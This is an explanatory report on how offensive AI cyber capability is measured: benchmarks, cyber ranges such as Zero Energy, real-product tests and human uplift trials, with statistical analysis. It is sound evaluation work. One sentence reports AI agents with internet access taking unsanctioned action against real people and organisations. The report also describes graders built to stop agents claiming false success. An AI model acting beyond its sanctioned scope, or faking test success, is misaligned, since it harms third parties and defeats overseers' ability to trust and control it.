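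Open-weight models still fail most of the harder tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the AI company Reflection's first open-weight model, compares Beam with other open-weight models on 50 of Irregular's private challenges. Each model could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge, and only the exact flag counted. The two strongest models solved 31 of the 50. Most models solved all or nearly all of the 14 easy challenges, but none solved more than six of the 14 hard ones. Only one model solved the single expert challenge.

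### Time horizons

A success rate depends heavily on which tasks the testers chose. AISI therefore also estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, such as 80 percent. Length here means the time a human expert would need. To estimate the horizon, AISI assigns a human completion time to each task in a suite of self-contained hacking problems and runs the model on the whole suite. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The model can complete some longer tasks too, but less reliably. The model itself may take more or less than 16 minutes on a task of that length.

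AISI tracks progress by how long the horizon takes to double. If it starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026, it lowered the estimated doubling time for the period since late 2024 to 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. The horizon would take about 39 months to grow from 16 minutes to eight hours at the slower rate and about 23 months at the faster one.

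Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. The suite has only six tasks that AISI expects to take an expert eight hours or more. By May 2026, about eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview was solving all six on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five and always solved the sixth when AISI removed the limit. AISI did not know whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

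The suite could no longer measure how far the models had advanced. Its longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and a horizon can be measured only if a model starts to fail as tasks get longer. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The limit allows comparison with older models, but it also makes every horizon shorter than it would be with a higher limit.

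The earlier doubling times are also uncertain. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also fitted the trend to few models, though leaving out any one of them kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other groups' results give similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from results on software engineering tasks by METR, a research non-profit. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten security professionals, estimated 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024. Lyptus put the horizon of the best models it tested at about three hours, but for a success rate of 50 percent, which always gives a longer horizon than 80 percent.

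### From puzzles to real flaws

CTF designers usually plant the weaknesses in their challenges, and the programs tend to be small. To test models on something closer to real security work, researchers began building tasks from flaws that developers had fixed in widely used software. Each fix left researchers with one version of the program that had the flaw and one that didn't.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 such flaws from 188 open-source projects. In the main version of the test, the agent receives the program's source code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The researchers run this input on the old and new versions of the program, with extra checks that force a crash when the program misuses its memory. The agent succeeds if the old version crashes and the new one does not. If both versions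 crash, the agent has found a different flaw, and ten of the flaws found this way were unknown to the maintainers.

The task is demanding even though the agent starts with a description of the vulnerability. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. The agent may have to search thousands of files for the relevant code. In 2025 the best result was 22 percent, by GPT-5. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached 85.6 percent and Anthropic's Mythos 5 83.8 percent, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*.

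An input that crashes a program does not give an attacker control of it, so even a perfect CyberGym score would not show that a model can carry out the hardest part of many attacks. The benchmark also covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, extends the benchmark to more of a defender's work. It uses 920 flaws from 139 projects to test whether an agent can find a flaw, demonstrate it and then write the patch.

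*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests the steps between crashing a program and taking control of it. It contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code on web pages. Google has hardened V8 against attack and pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of an eligible flaw, even a publicly known one. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, which puts it in a similar position to an attacker who studies a security update and then looks for machines that have not installed it.

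Lee and Brumley divide exploitation into 16 capabilities, grouped into five levels. The agent has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox, extend this access beyond the sandbox, and finally take control of the program. The grading program sets fresh random values for each check, so an agent cannot pass by printing a claim of success or copying a fixed answer. A capability counts only if the exploit works in three differently arranged rounds. None of the 429 submissions in which the agent had written fixed memory addresses into its code received credit.

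Each model had three attempts per flaw, with up to 300 steps in each, and the researchers counted the best result. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the 41 flaws and gained some controlled memory access with 13, but it got beyond the sandbox with only two and ran code of its own choosing with none, though it did so once when it used OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview triggered 37, gained controlled access with 35, got beyond the sandbox with 21 and ran its own code with 18. A test that counted only crashes would have shown a modest difference between the two models and left out the larger difference in how often they ran their own code.

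### Contamination and saturation

The ExploitBench results from May 2026 were soon out of date. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 percent. OpenAI was concerned about contamination because the 41 flaws were public and people had written about how to exploit them, so it built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026.

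Penligent, a security company, has published the scores from OpenAI's launch materials. They include results for two other benchmarks that use real flaws. ExploitGym tests exploitation in a wider range of software, and *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) tests bug hunting in two browser engines and the Linux kernel.

| Benchmark | Number of flaws | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, original version | 41 | 100% | 78.5% |
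| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 20 | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | 898 | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 344 | 85.4% | 79.1% |

Astra's score fell by 61 points on the newer flaws, and the score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell by 67. Contamination may explain much of this, but the newer flaws could also be harder, and with only 20 of them, each counts for five points. The scores alone don't show how much each factor contributed. Astra was still well ahead of Sol on the new version, so its lead does not depend on having seen the older flaws.

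Memorisation cannot explain everything Astra did. While working on the new version, it discovered two previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in V8 and used them as part of an exploit, although OpenAI had designed the test to measure how well the model could exploit known flaws. OpenAI said it was disclosing both zero-days to the maintainers.

Contamination can also be subtler than remembering an answer. ExploitBench's random checks stop an agent from getting credit for a copied solution, but Lee and Brumley saw models draw on general techniques from their training data, as a human expert would. They do not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case. Recall can still add to risk, because a model that has learned how to exploit a public flaw could help someone attack unpatched machines, though its score would exaggerate how well it handles new flaws.

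Comparing scores on older and newer flaws is one way to check for contamination. Wang and colleagues included 139 newer flaws in CyberGym and found no strong effect of contamination on the 2025 models. That result doesn't rule out contamination in the much higher scores of 2026, because developers may have trained the newer models after CyberGym became public. Private tasks like Irregular's avoid this problem, but outsiders cannot inspect them to judge whether they are fair or realistic.

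Saturation is a separate problem that also affects private tests, and it can hide differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how sceptics dismissed the alarm over Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of benchmarks. But ExploitBench, which was still difficult at the time, showed a large difference between the two. Developers have changed their tests accordingly. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported results on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and three other cyber tests, but not on Cybench or CyberGym.

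### From a score to a danger

A model could solve every task in a benchmark and still be unable to break into a hospital or a bank. In the benchmark, the agent is told which program to attack and what counts as success, and someone has already confirmed that each task has a solution. Nobody is defending the system, so the agent can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing.

The second of these conditions can make a large difference. A real attacker's chance of success against a given target is

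P(success) = P(usable flaw exists) × P(model exploits it, given that it exists)

A benchmark measures only how often a model succeeds when a target has a usable flaw, because every task in it contains one. If a model succeeds at 80 percent of such tasks but only 2 percent of real targets have a flaw it could use, it will break into 1.6 percent of real targets. Even that low rate may still be a concern, because an attacker who does not care which targets they break into could try a thousand and expect about 16 successes. The risk then depends on the cost of each attempt, which a success rate does not measure.

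The objection is also weaker for known flaws. When a company publishes a patch, it reveals that a flaw exists and roughly where. Wang and colleagues note that attackers routinely study patches to learn this. Anyone attacking an unpatched machine therefore knows there is something to find, much like an agent in ExploitBench. The guarantee that a task has a solution mainly inflates estimates of how well a model could attack a system with no known flaws.

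The lack of defenders and the clear goals are harder to discount. In ExploitBench the agent can submit its work for grading as often as it likes and learn which capabilities it has achieved. An attacker gets no such confirmation from a real target. Lee and Brumley also leave out the work of turning an exploit into a usable attack, which includes evading security software and dealing with uncertainty about which version the target runs. They warn against reading their scores as the rate at which real attacks would succeed.

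In late 2025, Irregular similarly distinguished solving a bounded puzzle from operating in an open-ended environment. Models could often write the right command, but they lost track of what they had learned about a network, drifted from their goal or failed to change plans that had stopped working. Later models have completed multi-stage attacks on simulated networks, so some of these weaknesses have diminished. Isolated tasks would not have revealed that change, because each task ends before such problems have much chance to appear.

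A defender of these tests can reply that they were useful for showing that a model was not dangerous, and were never meant to prove that one was. An agent that cannot solve an 11-minute puzzle, with the files in front of it and nobody trying to stop it, is unlikely to manage a real intrusion alone. The Cybench team relied on this reasoning when it released its code, explaining on its website that its testing "did not reveal significant risks". That was a reasonable conclusion given what models could do in 2024.

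By the same reasoning, an easy test loses its value. Suppose a model capable of serious attacks would pass a test 99 percent of the time, while only 10 percent of less capable models would pass. A failure then divides the odds that a model is capable of such attacks by 90, and a pass multiplies them by almost 10. Once 95 percent of the less capable models can also pass, a pass raises the odds by only about 4 percent. A failure would still be informative, but hardly any model fails.

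Harder tests can still provide this kind of reassurance for weaker models. Reflection judged that Beam would have only a limited effect on cyber risk, partly because it solved few of the hard challenges and failed the expert one. Its report describes strong performance on such challenges as "necessary but not sufficient" evidence that a model would help real attackers. Whether it is necessary depends on the threat. A model that cannot complete an attack alone might still save a skilled person weeks of work on one part of it, which a test of the model working alone does not measure.

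## What do simulated networks and real software show?

Evaluators can get closer to a real intrusion than an isolated task allows by testing whether an agent can take over a simulated company network, or by giving it real products in which nobody has planted a flaw. By December 2026, the best models were taking over AISI's hardest network in every completed run, and one of them had succeeded at more than a third of the challenges in a large test on real products. But nobody was actively defending the simulated networks, and no model had succeeded against the products that testers expected to be hardest.

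### What a cyber range adds

A cyber range is a group of simulated machines connected much as an organisation would connect them. The agent has to move from one machine to another until it reaches a goal, whereas in a capture-the-flag task it usually starts close to the weakness and the task ends when it has the flag. AISI began using ranges because even its expert-level tasks tested skills one at a time, while a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines and occupy human experts for hours, days or weeks.

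Besides testing planning and recovery from setbacks, a range exposes small failure rates, which add up over a long attack. If an attack has 32 independent steps and an agent succeeds at each one 95 percent of the time, it completes the whole attack with a probability of

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

or about one time in five. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so this is only an illustration, but it helps explain how a model can do well on isolated tasks and still rarely finish a range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of AISI's expert-level tasks on average, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but completed AISI's simulated corporate attack in only 2 of its first 10 attempts.

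### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI calls that corporate range The Last Ones. It represents a small, weakly defended company with about 20 machines in four sections of a network, according to The Decoder. The agent starts without login credentials. AISI planted a route through the network and divided it into 32 steps, from first surveying the network to controlling it completely, so AISI can also measure how far an unsuccessful agent got. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment.

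*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate attack, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. The best single run completed 22 steps, about two-thirds of the total. AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. (It later raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours.) On the industrial range, the newest models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third.

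The paper also measured the effect of a larger token budget. Progress rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps:

S(T) ≈ S(10M) + b × log₁₀(T / 10M)

Here S(T) is the average number of steps completed with T tokens, and b is the number of steps that a tenfold increase in tokens adds. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, so b was about 6. If the pattern continued, it would average about 22 steps with a billion tokens, though that is far more than AISI tested. The researchers saw no sign of the gains levelling off, and they noted that an attacker needs no particular technical skill to use more tokens.

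In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI gave it up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and it completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. A typical failure thus stalled a little past the halfway point, with much of the hardest work left. The model did not complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of that range, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

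GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones. Digital Watch reported that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI gave the figure as 3 of 10 in May. By then AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The April and May figures for Mythos Preview are both correct, but they describe different versions with the same name. AISI concluded that models' abilities can improve notably without a new release.

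AISI cautiously concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it access to the network. The range had no defensive software or active defenders, and the agent was not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and it began building harder ones.

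### Zero Energy

AISI published results from the hardest of these on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Under those conditions, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, though Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

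Zero Energy simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built the simulated network with SpecterOps, a US security company, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has three separately administered parts. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, safeguards on internal traffic, and software that watches individual machines for signs of an attack.

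The biggest difference between Zero Energy and The Last Ones is that AISI planted no route into Zero Energy's protected systems, so unlike the earlier tests, it might have had no solution. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, describes the aim as testing whether a model could find and use an attack path in a network that had passed an expert design review.

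The models also received much less guidance. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, but not how to do it. It described their work as "original and experimental security research", in which they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The behaviour is also evidence that the models were not mostly repeating solutions from their training data, although they surely relied on general techniques learned there.

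According to Zorz, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refer to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range, but as Thesis9 points out, the time taken to build a test does not show how long human attackers would have needed to pass it.

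Reliability affects the cost of an attack too. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker can expect to pay

c / p

for each success. At $168 per attempt, a model that succeeds 30 percent of the time costs $560 per success, while a model that almost always succeeds costs little more than $168. The move from occasional to regular success would therefore have made attacks like this several times cheaper even if the price of a run had stayed the same.

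### What made Zero Energy easier than a real target

The set-up error matters most for interpreting the result, because it let the models reach internal systems that they should have been able to reach only after breaking into something else. AISI gave them no login credentials, but it describes their starting position as "assumed compromise", much like that of an intruder who has already got into part of the network. The runs therefore provide good evidence about what the models can do once inside a network, but much weaker evidence about whether they could have got in. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will have one starting point outside the network and one inside it, so that AISI can measure the two abilities separately.

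AISI had also weakened the network in smaller ways. Zorz reports that AISI turned off one group of Windows protections because they did not work well inside the simulation, and that the machines lacked any security patches issued from September 2026 onwards. A real company with those protections on and its patches up to date might have held out longer. AISI also tested only whether the models could gain control of certain systems, not whether they could keep that control or do damage with it.

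The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or ageing equipment. AISI acknowledged that few organisations now run everything on their own premises. A larger network could be harder to attack because it takes longer to search and understand, or easier because it has more forgotten machines and more people who make mistakes. AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference.

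Disabling the safeguards is normal practice in a capability test, but it makes the result less applicable to ordinary users. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Constantin. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. The 12 successes therefore do not mean that any member of the public could have got the same help. They are more relevant to people who get past the safeguards, and to open-weight models. The NCSC expects open-weight models to gain comparable abilities during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

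The lack of internet access may also have held the models back. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an earlier cyber test in which agents with internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a skilled person guiding the agent could all have improved the results. AISI therefore calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" on the models' abilities, and it considers them consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models, the highest in the company's scheme. But the floor applies only to the conditions of the test, so a model that succeeds on Zero Energy without defenders could still fail on a network that has them.

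### How much ten or twelve runs can establish

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs doesn't necessarily have a 30 percent chance of success. If AISI ran another ten, it might see one success or five. An exact 95 percent interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For k successes in n runs, its lower limit p_L and upper limit p_U satisfy

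P(X ≥ k | p_L) = 0.025

P(X ≤ k | p_U) = 0.025

where X is the number of successes in n independent runs. For 3 successes in 10, the limits are about 7 and 65 percent. A model with a true rate of 7 percent would occasionally be lucky enough to succeed three times or more, and one with a true rate of 65 percent would occasionally be unlucky enough to succeed only three times or fewer.

When every run succeeds, the upper limit is 100 percent and the lower limit is easy to work out. The chance of 12 successes in a row is p¹², so

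p_L = 0.025^(1/12) ≈ 0.735

or about 74 percent. A model that failed a quarter of the time in the long run would still have about a 3 percent chance of completing all 12 runs.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
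| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May result | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The intervals for The Last Ones are too wide to show whether the April version of Mythos Preview was better at it than GPT-5.5. The rise from 3 to 6 successes between the two versions of Mythos Preview could also be luck. If both versions had the same underlying success rate, and 9 of their 20 runs succeeded, the successes would split at least this unevenly about 37 percent of the time. Cooling Tower is stronger evidence that the newer version had improved, because the April version never completed it.

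The main uncertainty in the Zero Energy result is how to treat GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run. Leaving it out is reasonable, because the fault had nothing to do with the model. If AISI had counted it as a failure, the model would still have succeeded in 11 of 12 runs, but the lower limit on its success rate would have fallen from 72 to about 62 percent.

The intervals apply only to repeat runs on one network. All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs started from the same position on a network with the same weaknesses. If one of those weaknesses suited the model's abilities, the model could succeed every time on Zero Energy and rarely anywhere else. To estimate how many companies' networks the model could take over, researchers would have to count networks instead of runs. Zero Energy counts as one success out of one, for which the same method gives an interval from 2.5 to 100 percent. Another hundred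 runs on Zero Energy would narrow the interval for repeat runs but not this one, because they would still test only one network. Even this wide interval would be valid only if the network had been drawn at random from those of real companies, and AISI designed Zero Energy itself.

### More targets: Irregular's scenarios and real products

Irregular, the testing company whose private puzzles showed the weakness of open-weight models, has two tests that cover a greater variety of targets. CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which an agent must plan and carry out a multi-stage attack and adapt when something goes wrong. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. No model Irregular had tested could complete any of its first scenario tests when it introduced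 them in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, even though the best models had already solved most of its single tasks.

These results make it less likely that the Astra models' success on Zero Energy was specific to that network. Astra was less reliable elsewhere, failing about two-fifths of the time on average. The scenarios are still simulations, though, and their designers decided what the agent would find.

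Irregular's second test, FrontierCyber, uses real products, including phones, routers, databases and online services. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the designers leave each product's normal defences in place where the test environment allows it, and they plant no flaws. For each challenge, they specify the product and its settings, the security outcome the agent has to achieve, and the agent's starting access, tools and budget. One goal might be to read protected information on a phone. The agent gets no hint about where a weakness might be or whether one exists.

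As in a capture-the-flag task, the designers hide a piece of text where only someone who has achieved the goal could read it, so retrieving it proves success. They also place markers that reveal partial progress. On some phones, for example, they install an app with a unique name that a web browser has no legitimate way of accessing. If that name appears in the reasoning of a model that has access only to the browser, the model has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches the goal.

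GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, or 38 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34, or 15 percent. Irregular sorts the challenges into four levels by predicted difficulty:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predicted difficulty levels do not match the results very well. Sol did about equally well on the three lower levels, and both models solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. When no flaw has been planted, nobody knows in advance how difficult a challenge is. Irregular estimates the difficulty from factors such as the product's complexity and how closely security researchers have already examined it, then compares the estimate with the models' results. For this reason, it advises against drawing conclusions from any single challenge.

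The predictions look better at the Elite level, where neither model solved any challenges, but that level cannot contain many. Sol's 34 successes on the three lower levels came at rates of 14 to 17 percent, so those levels must contain at least about 195 of the 226 challenges, leaving at most about 31 at the Elite level. Zero successes in 31 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11 percent. The result suggests that Astra could not regularly beat the most difficult products, but it does not show that Astra never could. Irregular concluded that Astra posed a meaningful risk to real systems, although its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

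During the tests, Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed, including flaws in a widely used database, a common browser and an up-to-date phone. Irregular is disclosing them to the developers responsible. The models could not have memorised these flaws. However, some tests were easier than attacking software in real use. For example, Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to take full control of an ordinary copy. Not all of the 86 successes were new discoveries, because some challenges use older versions of products with known flaws.

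Chance affects a result from 226 challenges less than one from a dozen runs. The exact interval for Astra's 38 percent is about 32 to 45 percent. Because this interval comes from many different challenges, it also gives some indication of performance on new targets, which the interval for Zero Energy does not. However, it applies only to targets similar to the ones Irregular chose, and the true uncertainty is greater if several challenges involve related products.

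Unlike simulated networks, real products change over time, which can alter how hard a challenge is. Once a developer has patched a flaw, a challenge that depended on it may become impossible. If the flaw becomes public while the challenge still uses the old version, the challenge becomes easier. Irregular therefore groups the challenges into dated snapshots and compares models only if it tested them on the same snapshot at the same time. It tested Astra and Sol on the same snapshot. Scores from June and September would not be comparable even on identical challenges, so FrontierCyber is better at ranking current models than at tracking progress over several years.

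### The missing defenders

The strongest objection to the range results is that nobody was trying to stop the attack. Zero Energy's machines had automated protection, an improvement on The Last Ones, but no person or AI system investigated alerts, cut off suspicious accounts or isolated machines. AISI says the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm on a live network.

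Defenders could greatly change the result, even if they usually miss what is happening. Suppose that in each hour of an attack they have a 5 percent chance of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. The chance that an attack lasting t hours finishes first is then

0.95ᵗ

At the median times on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra would finish about 45 percent of its attacks and GPT-6 Astra about 11 percent. In its fastest run, which took a little over five hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would have had about a 76 percent chance of finishing in time. Both models succeeded in every completed run without defenders, but the faster one would have a large advantage against this security team. The 5 percent figure is invented, and a faster attack might attract more attention, so these estimates only illustrate how much two models with perfect scores could differ against defenders.

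One of Irregular's results gives the objection some support. GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's longer scenarios, but Irregular also ran shorter tasks on three kinds of skill. Astra scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94 percent, and 100 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 percent. On evading detection, the skill that matters most against an alert defender, Astra scored 52 percent, barely above Sol's 51 percent.

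However, the models in AISI's ranges had no incentive to avoid detection, so they may have taken the quickest route and might have set off far fewer alarms if instructed to avoid them. The number of alarms they set off in an undefended range is therefore a poor guide to how easily defenders would catch them. Evading detection half the time may also be enough for an attacker who can try many organisations and can accept some failures.

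Many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night, or at all, so a range without defenders is a less unrealistic test for them. The NCSC takes roughly this view of the Zero Energy results. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of its basic security standards. It expected that defenders could probably detect such attacks, which helps only if somebody responds in time. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, the NCSC argued that the progress of these models changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

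Better tests could settle much of this disagreement. In April AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to incidents. Zero Energy has only the automated part. Irregular has proposed versions of its FrontierCyber challenges in which an agent fails if it sets off certain alerts. The most informative design would run the same model on the same network with and without a security team, because the difference in success rates would measure how much the team protects the network.

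## How much do models add to what human attackers can already do?

A model that can attack a network alone may add little to what a skilled attacker can already do. To measure what it adds, researchers have to compare people with and without the model, and few have done this for hacking. The published trials suggest that the chatbots of 2024 and 2025 gave beginners modest help at most, while a 2026 agent greatly helped people with some hacking experience. Real attacks are harder to learn from because nobody knows what the attackers would have achieved without AI.

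### Why a model's own score does not measure uplift

A model's score when tested alone can overstate uplift, because an attacker might have managed the same work unaided, or understate it, because a person can help the model when it gets stuck.

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They gave 40 people and one autonomous AI agent eight hours each to attack identical copies of a simulated network. Experts checked every reported weakness and awarded points for its severity. People without AI averaged about 27 points, people who used the same agent averaged about 66, and the agent alone scored 76. On this measure, the agent seemed to do slightly better without human help.

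Working alone, the agent never got past the outer part of the network. Of the 20 people who used it, 13 reached the internal machines, compared with 3 of the 20 who worked without AI. On its own, the agent spent its time on an outer system where it found many weaknesses but no way in, while one participant told it to abandon the same system and try another. The researchers ran the agent alone only once, so a second run might have gone better, but its score was a poor guide to how much it could help a person.

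### How a controlled trial measures uplift

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who works with the model. Any difference in skill or motivation between the groups is then accidental, and statistics can allow for it. If people choose for themselves, those who choose the model may already be more skilled or motivated.

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that in a contest on the training platform Hack The Box, about 73 percent of 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of 958 human-only teams. Teams had registered in one category or the other, so the gap may partly reflect who entered each. Help Net Security describes the advantage as largest among lower-ranked teams, while IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), covering the same contest,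 reports gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. A team's rank is not a reliable measure of its initial skill, because AI may have raised it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemistry and biology evaluations, lists problems that randomisation does not solve and that apply equally to hacking. A comparison group with internet access may get some AI help because search engines now include AI answers. Participants may also use a chatbot at home or share information with one another. This tends to make the groups more alike, so the model looks less useful than it is. Payment also matters, because a volunteer with little reason to persist may give up long before a criminal would.

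Small trials also leave a wide range of possible effects. Suppose that 5 of 50 people succeed without a model and 10 of 50 succeed with it. The success rates are 10 and 20 percent, a gain of 10 percentage points. An approximate 95 percent interval for the gain is

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n]

where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without the model and n is the number of people in each group. This gives

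0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.0032 + 0.0018) ≈ 0.10 ± 0.14

or from about −4 to +24 points. The number of successes doubled, yet the result is compatible with a slightly harmful model and with one that more than triples the success rate. To have the 95 percent chance of detection that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, a trial of this effect would need about 325 people in each group.

### Uplift to novices

Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested the company's Llama 3 405B model with 62 of its employees, half of them experts in attacking systems and half novices, who were technical staff without a security background. Everyone spent an hour on a hacking challenge without AI, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with the model as a chatbot. With the model, novices completed 22 percent more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less per phase,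 but neither they nor the experts improved significantly. No novice finished a whole challenge in either hour.

Wan and colleagues could not separate the model's effect from the effect of practice because every volunteer used the model second. What volunteers learned in the first hour would make the model look more useful, but some were running late for meetings or were reluctant to interrupt its long answers, which would make it look less useful. The researchers could have balanced out the practice effect by having half the volunteers start with the model. They acknowledged that their study could detect only large effects.

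*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave 157 people three attacks to carry out from start to finish. Half had access to leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among more technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, and most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant.

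An 18-point gain would matter if it were real, but a trial this size could easily produce one by chance. If half the participants were novices, for example, each group would have about 39 of them, and the margin of error could be as wide as 22 points either way. The difference between the novices' 18-point gain and the technical participants' 5-point gain is even less certain.

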